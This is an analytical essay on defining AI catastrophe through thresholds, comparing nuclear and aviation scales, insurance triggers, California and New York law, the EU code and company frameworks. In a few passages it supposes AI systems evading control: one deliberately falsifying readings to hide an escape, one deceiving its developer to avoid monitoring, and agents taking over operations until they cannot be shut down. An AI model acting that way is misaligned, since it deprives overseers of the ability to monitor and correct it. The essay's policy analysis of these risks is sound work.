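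### Two scales for the same accidents

The International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) rates accidents after they happen. The written criteria for its seven levels cover harm to people and the environment, damage to barriers inside the plant, and the loss of safety measures. Each level is supposed to be about ten times as severe as the one below. *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, from the Indian regulator AERB, treats severe core damage as enough for level 5 but requires a major radioactive release with widespread effects on health and the environment for level 7.

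Chernobyl and Fukushima are both rated level 7, the highest level on the International Nuclear Event Scale. When Japan raised Fukushima to level 7 in April 2011, the plant had released by then about a tenth as much radioactive material as Chernobyl, according to *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (Physics Today, 2011). An accident a hundred times worse than Chernobyl would also be rated level 7.

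The geophysicist David Smythe argued that Fukushima had shown the scale to be unfit for purpose, and later that year he proposed a continuous one. The magnitude of an accident is

M = log₁₀(20R),

where R is the radioactivity released into the air, in terabecquerels of iodine-131 or the equivalent. A tenfold increase in R adds 1 to M, and there is no maximum. In Smythe (2011), in *Appendix*, Chernobyl has a magnitude of 8.0. A tenth of its release gives 7.0, so the formula separates the two accidents that INES puts together.

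This precision depends on knowing R. Estimates for the 1957 accident at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union run from 74,000 to 1,850,000 TBq, or magnitudes 6.2 to 7.6. Smythe used an intermediate value of 7.3, which ranks Kyshtym above an accident of magnitude 7.0, but the lowest estimate would rank it below. INES simply puts Kyshtym at level 6.

Applying a scale's criteria still requires data. Japan first rated Fukushima at level 4 on the International Nuclear Event Scale. By 18 March, most of the damaged reactors had separate ratings of 5. In *Characterizing the Crisis at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*, Albright and Walrond objected that the reactors' emissions were a collective hazard. The rating later rose to 7 because of new figures for the release, not because anything had changed at the plant.

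INES is meant for telling the public quickly how serious an event is, and seven levels are probably enough for that. But the levels are a poor basis for comparing the worst accidents or estimating how often they happen. Smythe's scale is better for both, but it measures radioactivity rather than harm, and the same release does far more damage if it drifts over a city than if it blows out to sea.

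### One in a billion

In aviation, the reference event is a "catastrophic failure condition". *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an essay that collects safety limits from many industries, reproduces the criteria from US Federal Aviation Administration guidance. A failure is catastrophic if it would normally destroy the aircraft, kill several passengers, or kill or incapacitate the flight crew. Its probability must be below one in a billion per flight-hour.

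Regulators derived the limit of one in a billion per flight-hour from past accidents. Serious accidents had occurred about once per million flight-hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has around 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided this rate equally among them, which gives one per billion hours for each. Because the limit applies to each condition separately, an aircraft with 1,000 conditions, all at the limit, would have a total rate ten times what regulators intended.

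Manufacturers demonstrate compliance through analysis rather than by flying for billions of hours. They first list the ways each function could fail and classify them by their effects. For catastrophic failures, engineers use fault trees and measured failure rates to calculate a probability. They must also show that no single fault, however unlikely, can cause one.

Software is an exception because a programming error doesn't have a failure rate in the way that a worn pump does. Instead of asking for a rate, regulators ask the manufacturer to follow a development process whose strictness depends on how bad a failure would be. For the most critical software, this includes tracing the code back to written requirements and testing it thoroughly. A large neural network is hard to certify this way because nobody wrote its behaviour line by line.

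Even a strict threshold depends on putting each failure in the right class, which Boeing did not do with the 737 MAX. Software on the plane called MCAS could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing had classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would correct it within seconds. The ban on single points of failure therefore did not apply. Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS before two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

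### Paying for the event or the loss

Insurers have a commercial reason to distinguish an event from its damage. Indemnity cover pays for the customer's loss, so the insurer has to assess it first. Parametric cover pays an agreed sum when a measurement, such as wind speed or total rainfall, passes a trigger. It can pay within weeks because nobody has to inspect the damage or argue about it.

The drawback of insurance that pays when rainfall drops below a trigger is basis risk, the risk that the payment doesn't match the loss. Suppose rainfall drops below the trigger in 10% of years and crops fail in 10% of years, but both happen in only 7%. The farmer has a failed harvest and no payment in 3% of years, and a payment without a failed harvest in another 3%. The insurance doesn't pay for three in ten crop failures, even though the trigger occurs as often as the loss.

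Malawi's government had bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an insurer linked to the African Union. In 2016, after the rains failed, the government declared a national disaster and more than 6 million people needed food aid. But the insurer's model estimated that only about 21,000 people were affected, too few for a payment. The model was based on a slow-growing type of maize, and many farmers had switched to faster-growing types that needed rain at different times. The insurer corrected the model and agreed to pay about $8 million, months after the emergency began.

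A fixed payment also gives a farmer more reason than indemnity does to save part of the crop, because the farmer gets the full sum either way. A fixed fine on an AI developer lacks this advantage, because the farmer bears any remaining loss, while most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on other people.

### Which AI systems have a usable reference event

Hanauer explained why the AEC did not yet trust probabilistic analysis. He doubted that analysts had considered all the ways a reactor could fail, that their models matched real accidents, and that they had enough data on failure rates. His doubts concern conditions close to those a reference event must meet. The event must have a known causal link to the harm, people must be able to observe it, and there must be a record of its precursors, the smaller failures that can lead to it.

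Narrow AI systems can meet all three conditions for a good reference event. A collision works for a self-driving car because engineers know how collisions injure people, anyone can see that one has happened, and cars often have near misses. A specification for an AI controller in a chemical plant can use the plant's existing reference events, such as a leak or an explosion.

General-purpose models do much worse on the causal link. If every route to a given harm passes through event R, then

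P(harm) ≤ P(R),

and a limit on R also limits the harm, even if nobody knows how often R leads to it. But developers can't be sure that their lists of events cover every route. Where they do know a route, such as one through the acquisition of a biological weapon, they may not know how often it ends in an attack, which is the counterpart of the last two factors in the nuclear calculation.

At Three Mile Island, bad luck and poor design led the control panel to indicate that an open valve was closed, and the operators believed it. An AI system trying to escape its developer's control might falsify readings deliberately, so the absence of a recorded escape would be weaker evidence that none had occurred than the absence of a recorded meltdown. A successful cyberattack is easier to observe, though investigators may struggle to establish whether the attacker needed the model's help.

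AI developers can collect thousands of precursors, such as harmful answers, in an afternoon, but they have little data on how often these lead to serious harm. The record also quickly becomes less useful because a new model can have abilities that its predecessor lacked, whereas a valve in next year's reactor may be identical to one that has been in service for decades.

*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* argues that people accept probabilities of human extinction from AI far above the limits that other industries set for much smaller disasters. The comparison is a good argument for demanding more safety, but a regulator can't simply copy aviation's one-in-a-billion limit, which is credible because engineers can test components, calculate how they fail together and compare the results with a long accident record. The essay warns against rules that would invite "fake low probabilities" from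 AI developers, nearly the same phrase Hanauer used about General Electric.

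## The definitions in AI laws and company policies

Lawmakers and AI companies have had to define catastrophe without the long accident records that nuclear and aviation regulators can use. Some set numerical thresholds and others listed kinds of event, and the definitions differ widely. An incident that seriously injures 51 people can be catastrophic under California law, while OpenAI's policy sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

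### The current definitions

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and covers "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Under the definition that the California Legislature adopted, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

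- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The same definition appears in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrites the state's RAISE Act. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

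The European Union's code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code covers "systemic risk", the EU's nearest equivalent to catastrophic risk, but sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. It lists four risks that every company must assess: weapons of the kinds in California's list, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Companies must also look for other systemic risks. They then estimate the probability and severity of each risk, which they can express in a single word, such as "moderate", or in numbers, such as a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros.

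OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in 2025, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave nearly the same figures, but only as examples of large-scale devastation. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 and Meta's list of catastrophic outcomes give no figures. DeepMind's threshold for weapons refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which combines an expected loss with an unspecified cut-off.

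| Source | People | Money | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | One incident of a listed kind |
| New York, from January 2027 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | One incident of a listed kind |
| EU code of practice | No figure | No figure | Four listed risks, plus others the company identifies |
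| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | None |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | No figure | No figure | Harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta, 2025 | No figure | No figure | Named outcomes |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least 200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is about 40 times as high as California's for people harmed and 200 times as high for dollars of damage. OpenAI can't use its own threshold to avoid California's, because the state requires large developers to publish a policy for catastrophic risks as the law defines them. In May 2026 the company published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the new laws. That document's definition of systemic risk includes "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", which is close to California's wording.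 In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### California's definition, phrase by phrase

California's law sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, so an incident that badly burns 51 people and kills nobody meets it. Summaries of the law often get this number wrong. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the New York and California laws, gives California's threshold as "50+ deaths", which wrongly includes exactly 50 and leaves out serious injuries. Counting injuries makes the total quicker to establish, since nobody has to wait to see who survives. But the law doesn't define "serious injury", so developers and officials could disagree about borderline cases.

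Either figure is enough on its own, but harm of one kind doesn't count towards the other. An incident that kills 45 people and destroys $950 million of property meets neither threshold, although most people would consider it worse than one that injures 51 people or one that destroys $1.1 billion of property and hurts nobody.

The definition uses the words "foreseeable and material" instead of a probability. System B, introduced at the start, has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 6 million people. Someone might call this risk immaterial because of its low probability, but anyone who looked at the expected loss of 600 deaths a year would surely call it material. So although the law defines catastrophe by a threshold, the size of the harm can still matter when a court or company decides which risks are material.

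The phrase "single incident" specifies how to add up harm, which Peterson's utility threshold does not. A pandemic that began with one release of a pathogen would presumably count as a single incident, however long it lasted.

The statute requires both the harm and one of the listed causes, although Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* presents the casualty figure and the three kinds of incident as four alternatives. The condition that the model act without meaningful human oversight also applies to cyberattacks. If criminals direct a model step by step while it shuts down a hospital network and 200 patients die, the attack had human oversight, so it is not a listed incident unless the model also evaded someone's control. If a criminal instead gives an AI agent a target and comes back a week later, it is unclear whether choosing the target counts as "meaningful" oversight.

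The model must also "materially contribute" to the harm, so it need not be the only or main cause. Drafts of New York's bill set stricter tests for harm inflicted by a person. An early version from the New York State Senate excluded such harm unless the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely". A later version, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of those activities. That test would be hard to meet for terrorism, because hardly any release of a model would make an attack probable. California's wording avoids this problem, but nobody has yet had to decide how large a contribution is material. If a model wrote a tenth of the code for a piece of malware, the answer might depend on whether the attackers could have written that tenth themselves.

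One of several exclusions covers information that people can already find "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data. If other foundation models counted as sources, each developer could point to a rival's model that gives the same dangerous answer, and no developer would be responsible. The same problem arose for definitions that use the world without the agent as a baseline, because a rival's agent could lower it. The exclusion is still hard to apply when a model assembles an unpublished weapon recipe from facts in forty published papers.

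The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government and losses in equity value. If an attack destroys $300 million of equipment and the victim's shares fall by $5 billion, only the $300 million counts.

### What depends on the line

California requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to comply with what they publish. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state doesn't forbid developers to release a model that poses such a risk. Penalties depend on how serious the violation is, not on the harm, and the maximum is $1 million per violation.

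An earlier version of New York's bill would have banned the deployment of any model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A badly set threshold could have kept a useful model off the market or let a dangerous one through. That would have done more damage than a badly set threshold in California, where it mostly affects what companies have to write about.

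But the threshold matters a good deal to employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for safety who report that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public "resulting from a catastrophic risk". If an engineer reports a flaw that could kill 40 people in one incident, this protection applies only if the company has also broken the law's transparency rules, though California's general whistleblower law might still help. An engineer unsure whether the flaw would kill 40 people or 60 has to judge whether there is reasonable cause to believe it could exceed the threshold.

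California's law sets lower thresholds for reporting incidents. Developers must report even a single injury if it results from a loss of control over a model or from the theft of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They must also report when a model deceives them to escape monitoring, even if no one is hurt, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under the EU code, companies have ten days to report any death their model directly or indirectly led to. A death that follows a chatbot's bad medical advice would therefore be reportable in Europe but not, by itself, in California.

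### From $500 million to 50 people

SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, defined critical harm in 2024 as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes. It didn't specify how many casualties counted as "mass". It also included other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity, using agreed examples as a benchmark much as Greaves uses extinction. Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used in high-risk settings.

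SB 53 began with a different figure. In July 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that month, the bill required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. By September the number of people had fallen to 50. Taken alone, this made the law broader, but nearly every other change to the definition made it narrower:

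| | July 2025 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| People | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Damage | To "rights in money or property" | To property, not counting equity |
| Harm added up over | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | Conducting or assisting in one | Conducting one without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | With limited human intervention | With no meaningful human oversight |

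In September the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the amendments that had narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns, including dropping independent audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and adding the exemptions. The list omits the change from 100 to 50. The committee does explain why the bill lists the causes it does. A working group convened by Newsom had advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning dangers beyond those people already accept from older technology such as search engines. The committee argued that each listed activity used to require expert knowledge. A search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, whereas a frontier model can guide that person through making one.

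This is a reasonable argument for having a list, but it doesn't support a figure. It also doesn't fully fit the final list. A model that lets an amateur launch an attack that once required a skilled programmer creates a marginal risk whether or not the amateur supervises the model. The enacted version no longer covers such help, as the July version did.

The change in the threshold probably matters less than the changes in wording. Under the power law used earlier for the size of disasters, halving the threshold multiplies the probability of crossing it by 2^α, which is 2 if the tail index α is 1 and 4 if α is 2. Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ by far more than that. Removing "assisting in" a cyberattack excluded a whole class of attacks from the definition, however many people they might kill.

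New York's threshold changed in a similar way. The early version of the RAISE Act set it at 100 or more people or at least $1 billion, and Davis Wright Tremaine reports the same figures for the act that Hochul signed in December 2025. The early version had no "single incident" condition and added up all the harm from a developer's creation, use, storage or release of a model through the listed routes. This fits the idea that many deaths can be one outcome of a single decision. The 2026 amendment halved the number of people but added California's "single incident" condition.

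Neither state adjusts its $1 billion damage threshold for inflation. At 3% annual inflation, $1 billion would lose half its value in about 24 years, so less and less real damage would meet the threshold, while the casualty threshold stayed the same. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, but only to the law's definitions of frontier models and their developers. In New York, a new office will report each year from 2028 and may recommend changes to any part of the act.

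### Four test cases

The table shows whether four events would count under three of the definitions. The first and last events are real, and the other two are invented.

| Case | California | EU code | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | No | Possibly, if an AI model had caused it | No |
| Ten linked cyberattacks, $900 million each | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Slow loss of human control, no deaths | Probably not | Yes | No |
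| Minab school strike, 2026 | Almost certainly not | No | No |

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. AI did not cause the outage. If a frontier model had written and sent out the update, the loss would have been more than five times California's threshold, but the cause would not have been on California's list, because a bug is not a cyberattack and the model would not have evaded anyone's control. Even with a listed cause, the developer could argue that most of the $5.4 billion was lost business, not damaged or lost property. OpenAI's "economic damage" plainly includes lost business, but its threshold is hundreds of billions of dollars.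 The EU code requires companies to consider risks of major accidents and risks to critical infrastructure when they list risks, so a careful company might have included such a failure.

For the second case, suppose an AI agent acting without supervision uses the same software flaw to attack ten banks over a month and destroys $900 million of property each time. The total is $9 billion, but no single attack reaches $1 billion. California's Attorney General could argue that the attacks were one incident, since SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. The developer could reply that the July version covered any "scheme, or course of conduct" and that the Legislature removed those words. A court might accept either argument. The July version would have settled the question, as would the early New York bill. Under the EU code, each attack is a serious cybersecurity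 breach that the company must report within five days, though the company may combine similar incidents in one report.

In the third case, a company's AI agents take over more and more of its operations for several years, until nobody can reliably correct them or shut them down. Nobody dies and no property is lost. The EU code fits this case best, because it defines loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", with no mention of casualties. California's law lists evading control as a cause, but this case lacks the required harm. Because the law defines a risk rather than an outcome, the case would still qualify if it created a material risk of a later incident with more than 50 casualties. A permanent loss of control that stayed peaceful would never qualify, though SB 1047's clause on harms of comparable severity might have covered it. Under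 Greaves's definition, a worldwide version of this case could be an existential catastrophe, since it could destroy most of the future's expected value without killing anyone.

The last case is a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, during the war that began in February 2026. The US military was using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) covers reports attributing the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

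The strike killed more than twice as many people as California's threshold, in a single incident. But if a person approved the target, the strike had human oversight and none of the listed causes applies. If investigators found that nobody had meaningfully reviewed the target, the model's conduct would still have to be something like murder or assault if a human had done it, which is doubtful for a mistake based on old data. Either way, California's definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used only for military purposes, and OpenAI's definition requires thousands of victims. So the dispute about AI's role would probably not change the result under any of the three definitions.

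### Who chooses the number

Aviation regulators derived their limit of one in a billion from accident rates and the number of ways an aircraft can fail. The AI figures have no comparable derivation. OpenAI says it sets a high bar because the most severe risks should receive attention in proportion to their size, and adds that its other safety measures deal with many smaller harms. This explains why the company wants a separate policy for very large disasters, but not why it sets the threshold at thousands of deaths instead of hundreds.

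A company that sets its own line can also make its products look safer by setting it high. Suppose a developer estimates a one-in-a-million chance per year that its model will kill 2,000 people or more. Under the same power law as before,

P(L ≥ 50) = P(L ≥ 2,000) × 40^α.

With α = 1, the chance of killing 50 or more is 1 in 25,000, and with α = 2 it is 1 in 625. The developer could truthfully report one in a million, the chance of killing 2,000 or more, to readers who assume California's definition. The gap between the two probabilities is smaller when the tail is heavier, because a larger share of the disasters above 50 deaths are also above 2,000.

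The choice of definition also affects which dangers a company studies. The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion, and its highest level was a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The 2025 version dropped the category because OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't fit its criteria for severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. He accepted that persuasion partly calls for a response from society as a whole, but thought OpenAI was still responsible. His objection seems right for the highest level at least, since a model that persuasive could presumably get thousands of people killed. Companies that follow the EU code have less freedom, because harmful manipulation is one of the four risks they must assess however they define severe harm.

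Companies have more freedom over how much risk to accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the EU code lets them decide this for themselves. The code requires them to fix their criteria in advance, so they can't relax them when a profitable model turns out to be dangerous. The criteria must also be measurable and include a safety margin, and each company has to justify them to the EU's AI Office.

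Fixing criteria in advance constrains a company, but the company can revise its policy between models. The EU code requires a record of what changed and why, and California requires large developers to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. These rules make it hard for a company to change its criteria secretly, but it can still loosen its criteria openly. If every company did so at about the same time, none would look unusually lax.

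Lawmakers can stop developers from choosing their own thresholds by setting one in law, as California and New York did. Their figure of 50 is no better justified than OpenAI's thousands, but it is the same for all developers, which makes their assessments easier to compare and gives critics one threshold to dispute instead of a dozen. In a law that mostly requires companies to publish information, these advantages may matter more than whether the threshold is 50 or 100. The lack of a justification would be a much more serious defect in a law that banned models above a certain risk.

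*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the 2025 evaluation that quoted Meta's policy, provides the broadest evidence on what companies have written. It scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they organise responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost no company had set a quantitative limit on the risk it would tolerate, specified which AI abilities would lead it to pause development, or searched systematically for unknown risks.

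The first of these gaps matters most for definitions of catastrophe. A company can define severe harm as thousands of deaths and still not say whether it would accept a one-in-a-hundred or a one-in-a-million chance of that harm. Without a limit on likelihood, lowering the threshold from 2,000 deaths to 50 might not change which models the company releases.

A company could object with some justification that too little data exists on AI catastrophes to estimate such probabilities well enough to make a limit useful. The objection that standards from older industries are unfair to a new one is weaker. By the evaluation's scoring, a company that adopted the best practice any of the twelve already followed on each criterion would have scored 52%, so even the highest scorer could have improved its score by half by copying its competitors. The scores are also limited because they measure written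 policies. A company might ignore an excellent policy, or test its models carefully despite having a vague one.

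## Limits for several levels of harm

California's law and OpenAI's policy each set a single threshold, so a disaster that kills 6 million people counts the same as one that barely crosses it. Regulators of nuclear plants, tunnels and dangerous cargo often set a series of limits instead, requiring larger accidents to be rarer. Each limit is a threshold, but together they account for magnitude.

### Frequency–severity curves

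Let F(N) be the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. A graph of F(N) against N is a frequency–severity curve, or F-N curve. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, construct the curve by adding up, for each N, the frequencies of all the accidents a system could have that kill at least N people. A regulator draws a limit on the same graph, and the system passes if its curve never rises above the limit.

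The usual limit is

F(N) ≤ f × (t/N)^a,

where f is the frequency the regulator allows for t or more deaths. On logarithmic scales this is a straight line with slope −a. Suppose a regulator allows an accident with 50 or more deaths once in 10,000 years. An accident with 5,000 deaths is 100 times as large. At slope −1 it has to be 100 times as rare, so the limit is once in a million years. At slope −2 it has to be 100², or 10,000, times as rare, so the limit is once in 100 million years.

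| Deaths | Slope −1 | Slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Once in 200 years | Once in 4 years |
| 50 or more | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 10,000 years |
| 5,000 or more | Once in a million years | Once in 100 million years |
| 500,000 or more | Once in 100 million years | Once in a trillion years |

The steeper limit is stricter above 50 deaths but looser below that. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, therefore defines a limit by both its slope and its value at one death. The definition also allows an optional cut-off in deaths, probability or both. A regulator could use a cut-off to forbid any design that might kill more than a million people, however unlikely.

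The slope determines how much weight the limit gives to large accidents. A slope of −1 is neutral between large and small accidents. N × F(N) is constant along the limit, so an accident that kills 5,000 people at its permitted frequency causes as many expected deaths per year as one that kills 50. At slope −2, N² × F(N) is constant, so the regulator treats one accident with 5,000 deaths as being as bad as 10,000 accidents with 50 deaths each, although the small accidents would kill 100 times as many people in total. This matches the k² measure of harm in Stefánsson's example of the trains and the roads.

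The Dutch nuclear industry uses a slope of −2. According to Koessler and colleagues, its limit is 1 in 100,000 per year for 10 deaths and 1 in 10 million per year for 100 deaths. Rheinberger and Treich found little evidence that most people dislike concentrated losses, so a regulator who chooses this slope needs another justification, such as the lasting damage to a society that loses many people at once.

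Systems A, B and C, introduced at the start, all fail the slope −1 limit. A exceeds it by a factor of 1.2, C by 8,000 and B by 120,000. This ranking matches the order of their expected losses, while the ranking by the single threshold of 50 deaths does not. B's developer also gets credit under the slope −1 limit for an emergency shutdown that cuts the deaths from 6 million to 6,000, because B would then exceed the limit by a factor of only 120. Testing that makes the accident 10% less likely would reduce the factor only to 108,000.

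### Objections to the curves

A system passes or fails at the point where its curve is highest relative to the limit, and the rest of the curve doesn't matter. System A fails with an expected loss of 0.006 deaths per year. Now take a system whose curve follows the slope −1 limit exactly, from one death up to 8 billion. It passes, but its expected loss is

0.005 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8,000,000,000) ≈ 0.117 deaths per year,

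nearly 20 times that of A. So even a limit that is neutral about the size of accidents can reject the system with the lower expected loss.

Regulators also disagree widely about where to put the limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Britain treated one in a million as acceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while Switzerland treated one in a billion as unacceptable for tunnels and fixed installations. Regulators agree much more about the risk to a single person, for which many use a limit of one in a million per year.

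The limit also needs a defined scope, since separate limits for each AI model can add up to a large total. US space regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast from a rocket launch. In 2016 they replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which left the total about the same and simplified licensing. An AI regulator could likewise set one combined limit for all of a company's models.

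For AI, the most serious problem seems to be the lack of evidence about large accidents. By the 3/n rule, confirming a limit of once in 100 million years would take 300 million system-years without such an accident. The slope of the limit also matters greatly if harm follows a power law. With a tail index of 1, a system that meets the slope −1 limit at 50 deaths also meets it at every higher death toll. To meet the slope −2 limit up to 8 billion deaths, its chance of killing 50 or more would have to be 160 million times lower than the permitted 1 in 10,000. In practice this would be a ban, and it would depend on a tail index that nobody can measure.

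Many regulators use two limits instead of a single pass-or-fail threshold. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable. Between the two limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means adding safety measures until their cost is grossly disproportionate to their benefit. For a member of the public near a British nuclear plant, the upper limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per plant-year, and a chance below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Risks between the limits require an estimate of magnitude, because judging whether a measure's cost is disproportionate depends on how much harm it would prevent. Critics call the principle vague and say it can stifle innovation.

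### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

A company can use a risk threshold, whether a single limit or a whole curve, in two ways. Koessler and colleagues call the use direct if the company estimates the risk of a planned release and compares it with the limit. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safeguards and estimates again. Direct use is more common in other industries. Exceeding the limit could lead to a ban, or it could only oblige the company to inform its board or a regulator, or to run further tests.

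The indirect use is to work backwards from the limit to a capability threshold. Suppose the limit on AI-assisted biological attacks with 1,000 or more deaths is 1 in 10,000 per year. Analysts estimate that five groups a year try to acquire a weapon, and that one in 50 of those that succeed would kill that many people. If the model raises each group's chance of success by s, the added risk per year is about

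5 × s × 1/50 = s/10.

This stays within the limit if s is at most 1 in 1,000. The capability threshold is therefore the level of biological ability at which the model would raise a group's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. The company still has to work out which test scores correspond to that level.

Koessler and colleagues recommend the indirect use and allow the direct one as a supplement, in case the capability thresholds are wrong or out of date. For now, they would use risk estimates to inform both kinds of decision but not to determine them. Starting from risk lets a company measure every danger in the same unit. A company that sets its thresholds for hacking and biology separately may accept far more risk from one than from the other without noticing.

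A limit fixed in advance gives the company more reason to produce a low estimate. One safeguard is to split the estimate into steps and give each to a different assessor, since someone who sees only one step can't easily steer the final number. For a biological attack, one assessor could estimate the chance that a group acquires a pathogen, and another the chance that the group then succeeds in releasing it.

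Companies nevertheless rely mostly on capability thresholds, largely for practical reasons. They can test a model's abilities themselves before release. To estimate risk, they would also need to know how many malicious groups exist and what those groups want, and governments hold most of that information. There have been too few serious incidents for companies to infer it from past cases.

### What ability leaves out

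In the biological example, suppose the number of groups trying to acquire a weapon rises from five to 50. The permitted value of s falls to 1 in 10,000, but the model's test scores stay the same, so a company that looked only at capability would have no reason to change anything. A capability threshold can also be too strict if malicious groups can't get access to the model or society has good defences.

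*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves". It argues that benchmarks are most useful for showing whether an ability exists, not how likely or harmful its use would be. The 22 experts at the team's workshop broadly agreed that benchmarks need to be tailored to specific risk scenarios. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that safeguards become harder to justify when the threshold isn't tied to a particular accident. Without an estimate of how much risk a model adds, nobody can say whether a filter that stops 90% of dangerous requests is enough.

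In its May 2026 governance framework, OpenAI writes that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but its published risk tiers mainly describe what a model can do. The highest cyber tier, for instance, closely resembles the "Critical" threshold in the company's other policy and includes no figure for how often a model at that level would contribute to an attack or how much damage would follow.

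Ziosi and colleagues also find that companies often leave out a safety margin in case tests underestimate a model's capabilities or safeguards fail. OpenAI does describe one, and it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence.

Choosing a baseline is another difficulty. Many companies measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, and some compare the model with their own previous one or a competitor's. Each model can then appear to add little risk while the total keeps growing, much as in Stefánsson's example of ten small policy changes. One of OpenAI's biological tiers avoids this by comparing the model's help with the tools available in 2021. That baseline stays fixed, but estimating what people could do with 2021 tools will become harder as fewer people work that way.

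Companies also tend to judge each risk separately. Ziosi and colleagues found that safety policies mostly leave out how to add risks together, or whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Some other industries let an operator offset a risk in one place with an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. That is hard to apply to AI, where one risk might be a number of deaths and another a loss of privacy.

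Jackson and colleagues compare two methods for estimating risk itself. In a scenario-based method that Malcolm Murray and colleagues proposed in 2025, analysts choose representative attacks and estimate how often attackers try, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage results. They then run many computer simulations to produce a range for the yearly damage. A regulator could use the simulated losses to draw a frequency–severity curve.

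The other method, from an earlier paper led by Jackson, uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that influence it. The network includes defences as well as attackers and is meant to calculate the probability of crossing a chosen risk threshold. A standard network can't directly represent feedback, such as attackers changing their methods in response to a new defence.

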